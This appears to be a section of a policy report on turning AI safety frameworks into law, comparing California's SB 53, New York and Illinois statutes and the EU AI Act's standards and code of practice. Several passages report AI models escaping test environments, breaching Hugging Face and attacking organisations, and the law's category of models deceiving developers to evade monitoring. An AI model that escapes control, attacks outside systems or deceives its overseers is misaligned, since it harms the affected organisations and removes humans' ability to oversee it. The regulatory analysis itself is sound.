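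AI mostly lacks demanding buyers. Some buyers do ask whether a supplier follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF, but few seem to ask whether another framework would protect people better. They may also have less power than the timber retailers did, because a shop can usually buy planks elsewhere, while only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. Demand can run out even in forestry, where Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2015), in *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?*, wondered whether the two labels would soon hit "ceilings" if too few customers wanted certified wood.

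Governments are probably the best candidates for this role. Overdevest and Zeitlin credit much of the spread of private forestry labels to governments that accept the certificates as evidence when they buy wood. They list eight such governments, including those of Germany, Japan and the UK. A health ministry that buys software for reading chest scans could similarly publish a list of the AI frameworks it accepts, explain what the rejected ones lack, and require every bidder to report how many tumours its software misses on the same set of scans.

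## When law makes a chosen framework binding

A health ministry that publishes a list of acceptable frameworks influences only the companies that want to sell to it. A legislature can bind every company in its territory, and it can do so without writing all the technical rules itself. Colorado and Texas gave companies a legal defence for following a framework. Three other designs impose duties:

- California lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework, then requires the developer to publish it and obey it.
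- The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard get the benefit of the doubt.
- The EU also offers developers of general-purpose models a code of practice, and the European Commission supervises them whether or not they sign it.

All three leave companies some choice of framework, but they differ on the four tests of accountability.

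| Test | California's SB 53 | EU harmonised standards | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The large developer | Mainly the provider of the system | The provider of the model |
| Do outsiders know the standard? | Yes, apart from redactions | The law is public, but standards bodies usually sell the standards | The code is public; companies' detailed reports mostly are not |
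| Can an overseer judge the conduct? | The attorney general can, but has no routine inspections | National authorities can, though providers often assess themselves first | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| What are the consequences? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and product recalls | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### California's rule: publish a framework and obey it

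The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year.
2. Publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.
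3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.
4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework.

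A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A lender's unfair refusals to lend would not count, however many borrowers they affected.

The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. One is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This partly creates the duty suggested under the badge model, to disclose which frameworks a company follows. But a developer could apparently satisfy this requirement by saying it had considered the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted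 neither. The statute also doesn't require the developer to list which parts of a framework it left out.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety policy legally enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own policy risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so enforcement depends heavily on one official's interest and budget. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

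A company can still weaken its framework, so this rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. But a company that makes a material change must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

If the law binds a company to the framework it chooses, the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose developer A promises not to release any model unless its classifiers stop 95% of dangerous requests, while developer B promises only "robust" classifiers. Both then release models whose classifiers stop 90%. A has broken its framework and B probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. A's lawyers will presumably recommend vaguer wording for next year's version.

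Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It had set out a narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore interpreted an unclear rule it had written itself, when a stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

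The same group's second accusation concerned a more specific promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models. If the group is right about what OpenAI promised, this accusation should be much easier to prove than the first, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

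The statute offers some protection against vagueness. A developer has to address all ten topics, so it can't avoid a difficult one altogether. If its framework barely covers thresholds, the attorney general could argue that it has failed to publish a compliant document, which is itself a violation. The ban on misleading statements also applies to companies with vague frameworks. Developer B could still violate it by telling the public that its classifiers stop nearly everything, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

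How much detail a framework needs remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi, 2026), lists the level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements the law. According to the report, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article (2025) similarly described requirements that companies could fill in as they worked out best practices. The flexibility is therefore deliberate, but the objection about vagueness will remain unresolved until officials or a court decide that some framework is too vague.

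Ziosi and the other writers also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models. Their experience is relevant, though some now have a stake in the outcome. One has joined Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's sales. The fine alone probably gives such a company little reason to make its framework vague, but it also gives it little incentive to comply. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might cost it far more.

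Vagueness may matter less than the lack of inspection. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developer A's promise of 95 is precise, but an outsider couldn't tell that the true figure was 90. A developer that used no outside evaluators would comply with the second duty by disclosing that fact.

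Supporters reply that disclosure has to come first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing the tests by statute, but not against independent checks of the results.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model. Each requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The three laws differ mostly in enforcement, according to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

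| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

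Illinois legislated last, so it could draw on the California and New York laws. Where the two differed, it generally took the more robust version, according to DLA Piper (2026). Legislators can evidently learn from one another, as defenders of variety hope companies will, and here the borrowing raised the standard.

The Illinois audit is the main addition. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the parts of documents that the developer redacts for the public. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, identify any material deviations, recommend improvements and explain how the auditor handles conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If developer A operated in Illinois, an auditor could discover that its classifiers stopped only 90 requests in 100.

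The audit has familiar weaknesses. The developer hires the auditor, as a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. The auditor also compares the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote, so developer B might pass. Even so, legislators elsewhere have found audits hard to enact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company approaches by the think tank CSIS, reports that California's legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition.

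Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to leave these states out. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer can probably write one framework for all three states, and each state's attorney general can then examine it. This provides some of the benefits of redundancy without adding another framework for the public to understand. But if the framework omitted a danger, all three offices would miss it.

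### Europe's rule: one legal requirement, several ways to meet it

Under SB 53, each company sets much of its own standard. Under the EU AI Act, legislators set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 40 makes one way of meeting them easier to defend than the others. A standard acquires this status in three steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard covering particular requirements of the Act.
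2. Committees of experts draft it, invite comments and hold a vote.
3. The Commission assesses the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited the standard, regulators must presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut the presumption with evidence. A provider may use another method instead, but then it has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

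This design handles framework shopping better than the others. If the company that built our lender's credit model prefers the AI RMF, it can use it throughout, but it must still show that the model satisfies the Act's articles on data, human oversight, accuracy and so on. A lenient framework would save the company some work at first but leave it with more to prove later. In Texas, by contrast, a weak framework might have been enough to earn protection.

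#### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission asked for a different quality management standard instead of citing ISO/IEC 42001.

The certificate also covers a company's management, but, as Dhiman points out, the Act's duties apply to each system. The credit model's provider would still need evidence that this model is accurate enough for its purpose, though the certificate may help the provider organise that evidence.

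Bowen and Lölfing expect companies that operate on both sides of the Atlantic to keep two versions of some documents, tests and quality systems, because European harmonised standards only partly match the frameworks Americans use. This duplication is a drawback of having several frameworks, and Article 40 does not remove it.

#### Late standards and the 2026 delay

The European standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were still inviting comments on a draft of the quality management standard.

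In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it had decided that the standards were ready, or at a final deadline, if that came first. Bowen and Lölfing report that negotiators dropped the link to the standards in May 2026 and kept only the fixed dates in 2027 and 2028.

Fixed dates give companies good reason to want the standards finished. Experts from industry help to write the standards, and under the Commission's proposal they could have gained their employers time by working slowly. Now the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready, and a company without a harmonised standard will find it harder to prove compliance. But the duties can't start early even if the standards are finished ahead of time, so borrowers must wait until December 2027 at the earliest.

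Two weaknesses will remain even then. The Act, as adopted, lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own conformity without an outside body. And if the standard lets the provider choose and justify its own accuracy threshold, as the JRC expects some standards to do, the presumption may protect a provider that has chosen a low one. A national government can object to a harmonised standard it thinks is too weak, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

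### A code of practice with a supervisor

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, when no harmonised standard was ready for them either. The EU instead used a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing a systemic risk.

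Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties in the Act apply to companies that refuse the code as well as to those that sign it, so xAI cannot keep only the easy parts of the framework, even if its choice looks that way at first. It still has to meet the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta has to meet all of them. Both companies must explain to the Commission how they meet these duties. Outsiders also know exactly which chapters each company rejected, which is more than they can learn from a company that "draws on" several frameworks.

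The safety and security chapter borrows from the publish-and-obey approach, since each signatory writes its own framework. But signatories must submit their frameworks, along with a report on each model concerned, to the Commission's AI Office, which can therefore read details that the public cannot. The code also covers a wider range of risks than the American laws. CSIS finds that the state laws and bills concentrate on mass casualties and very large financial losses, while the EU includes dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

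For the first year, the Commission could do little to a company that ignored its duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times California's penalty for a single violation.

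### One breach, several overseers

The first serious test of these laws came in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so it was clear which company was responsible for each, but it was harder to determine whether either had broken a law.

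SB 53 turned out to cover very little of what had happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a report by Politico that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. It includes four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
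- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model that hacks another company without injuring anyone could plausibly meet only the last of these, and the developer could still dispute that the model had deceived it or that the risk had materially increased. The legislature defined incidents mostly by the harm they cause, so an event that hurt nobody did not have to be reported, even if it was a serious warning. In the OECD's terms, the law covers incidents much better than hazards.

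State officials turned to other laws. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

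California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state alleges OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

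A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether a company has a safety framework or which one it follows. A deception claim is different, because the state must compare what the company told people with what it did. Published frameworks could be useful evidence for that comparison, even where SB 53 itself provides no penalty. Companies may unfortunately conclude that they should publish as little as possible, but SB 53 limits how little they can publish.

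The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the time that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied to the incidents. The latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

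The legal dispute is over whether the Act's exemption for research activities covers the two breaches, both of which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Commission can't impose its large fines for this kind of accident. A developer could then cause serious damage with an unreleased model and face less scrutiny under the Act than it would after a commercial launch.

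Enforcement so far consists of one lawsuit, a subpoena, and several requests for information. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have collected a penalty under its new AI law. That is not surprising in the first year, but it leaves the fourth test, whether consequences follow, largely unproven for all three designs, and the harmonised standards have not been tested at all.

### New proposals: a common floor or another layer?

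If a law makes them binding, most of the recent proposals could become a common floor, a minimum that every company must meet whichever framework it prefers. Otherwise, they could become another layer, one more document that a company may cite.

The newest voluntary document clearly adds another layer. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. The commitment could still gain some legal force through SB 53. If officials came to regard it as an "industry-consensus best practice", large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they approach it.

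Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his example. The authority is private, but American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version that companies could leave whenever they liked would lack the compulsory membership that makes the original effective.

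Proposals to strengthen SB 53 would raise its existing minimum requirements. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, asked California in August to go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, although the $500 million revenue threshold spares the smallest ones. In November, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers called on the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Given what happened after the Hugging Face breach, a wider definition of a reportable incident seems the most urgent change.

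California is also interested in compulsory audits, though News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that legislators are still learning what AI evaluators do and where they can go wrong. DLA Piper describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a new Virginia law orders a study of a similar scheme. Licensing would set a minimum standard for auditors. It would help most where a company can choose its own auditor, as in Illinois, because a licensing body could remove one that was consistently too lenient.

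OpenAI also supports a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Whether such a law sets a common minimum standard will depend mainly on what it does to the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national framework that would override state laws it considers burdensome, according to CSIS. If Congress replaced the three state laws with equally strict rules, developers would face one standard instead of three and the public would lose no protection. If the federal rules were weaker, the country would have the single lenient framework that critics of consolidation fear.

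Congress could also add federal rules and leave the state laws in place. The states have partly prepared for this. California can designate a federal incident-reporting standard, and a developer that meets it does not have to meet the state's version. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of more of its law, but only if that standard also matched its requirements on risk assessment and independent audits.

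These provisions include the strictness test that Texas left out. A federal rule qualifies in California only if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal rule that gave developers 90 days to report an incident would probably fail, since California allows 15. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also violates California's law.
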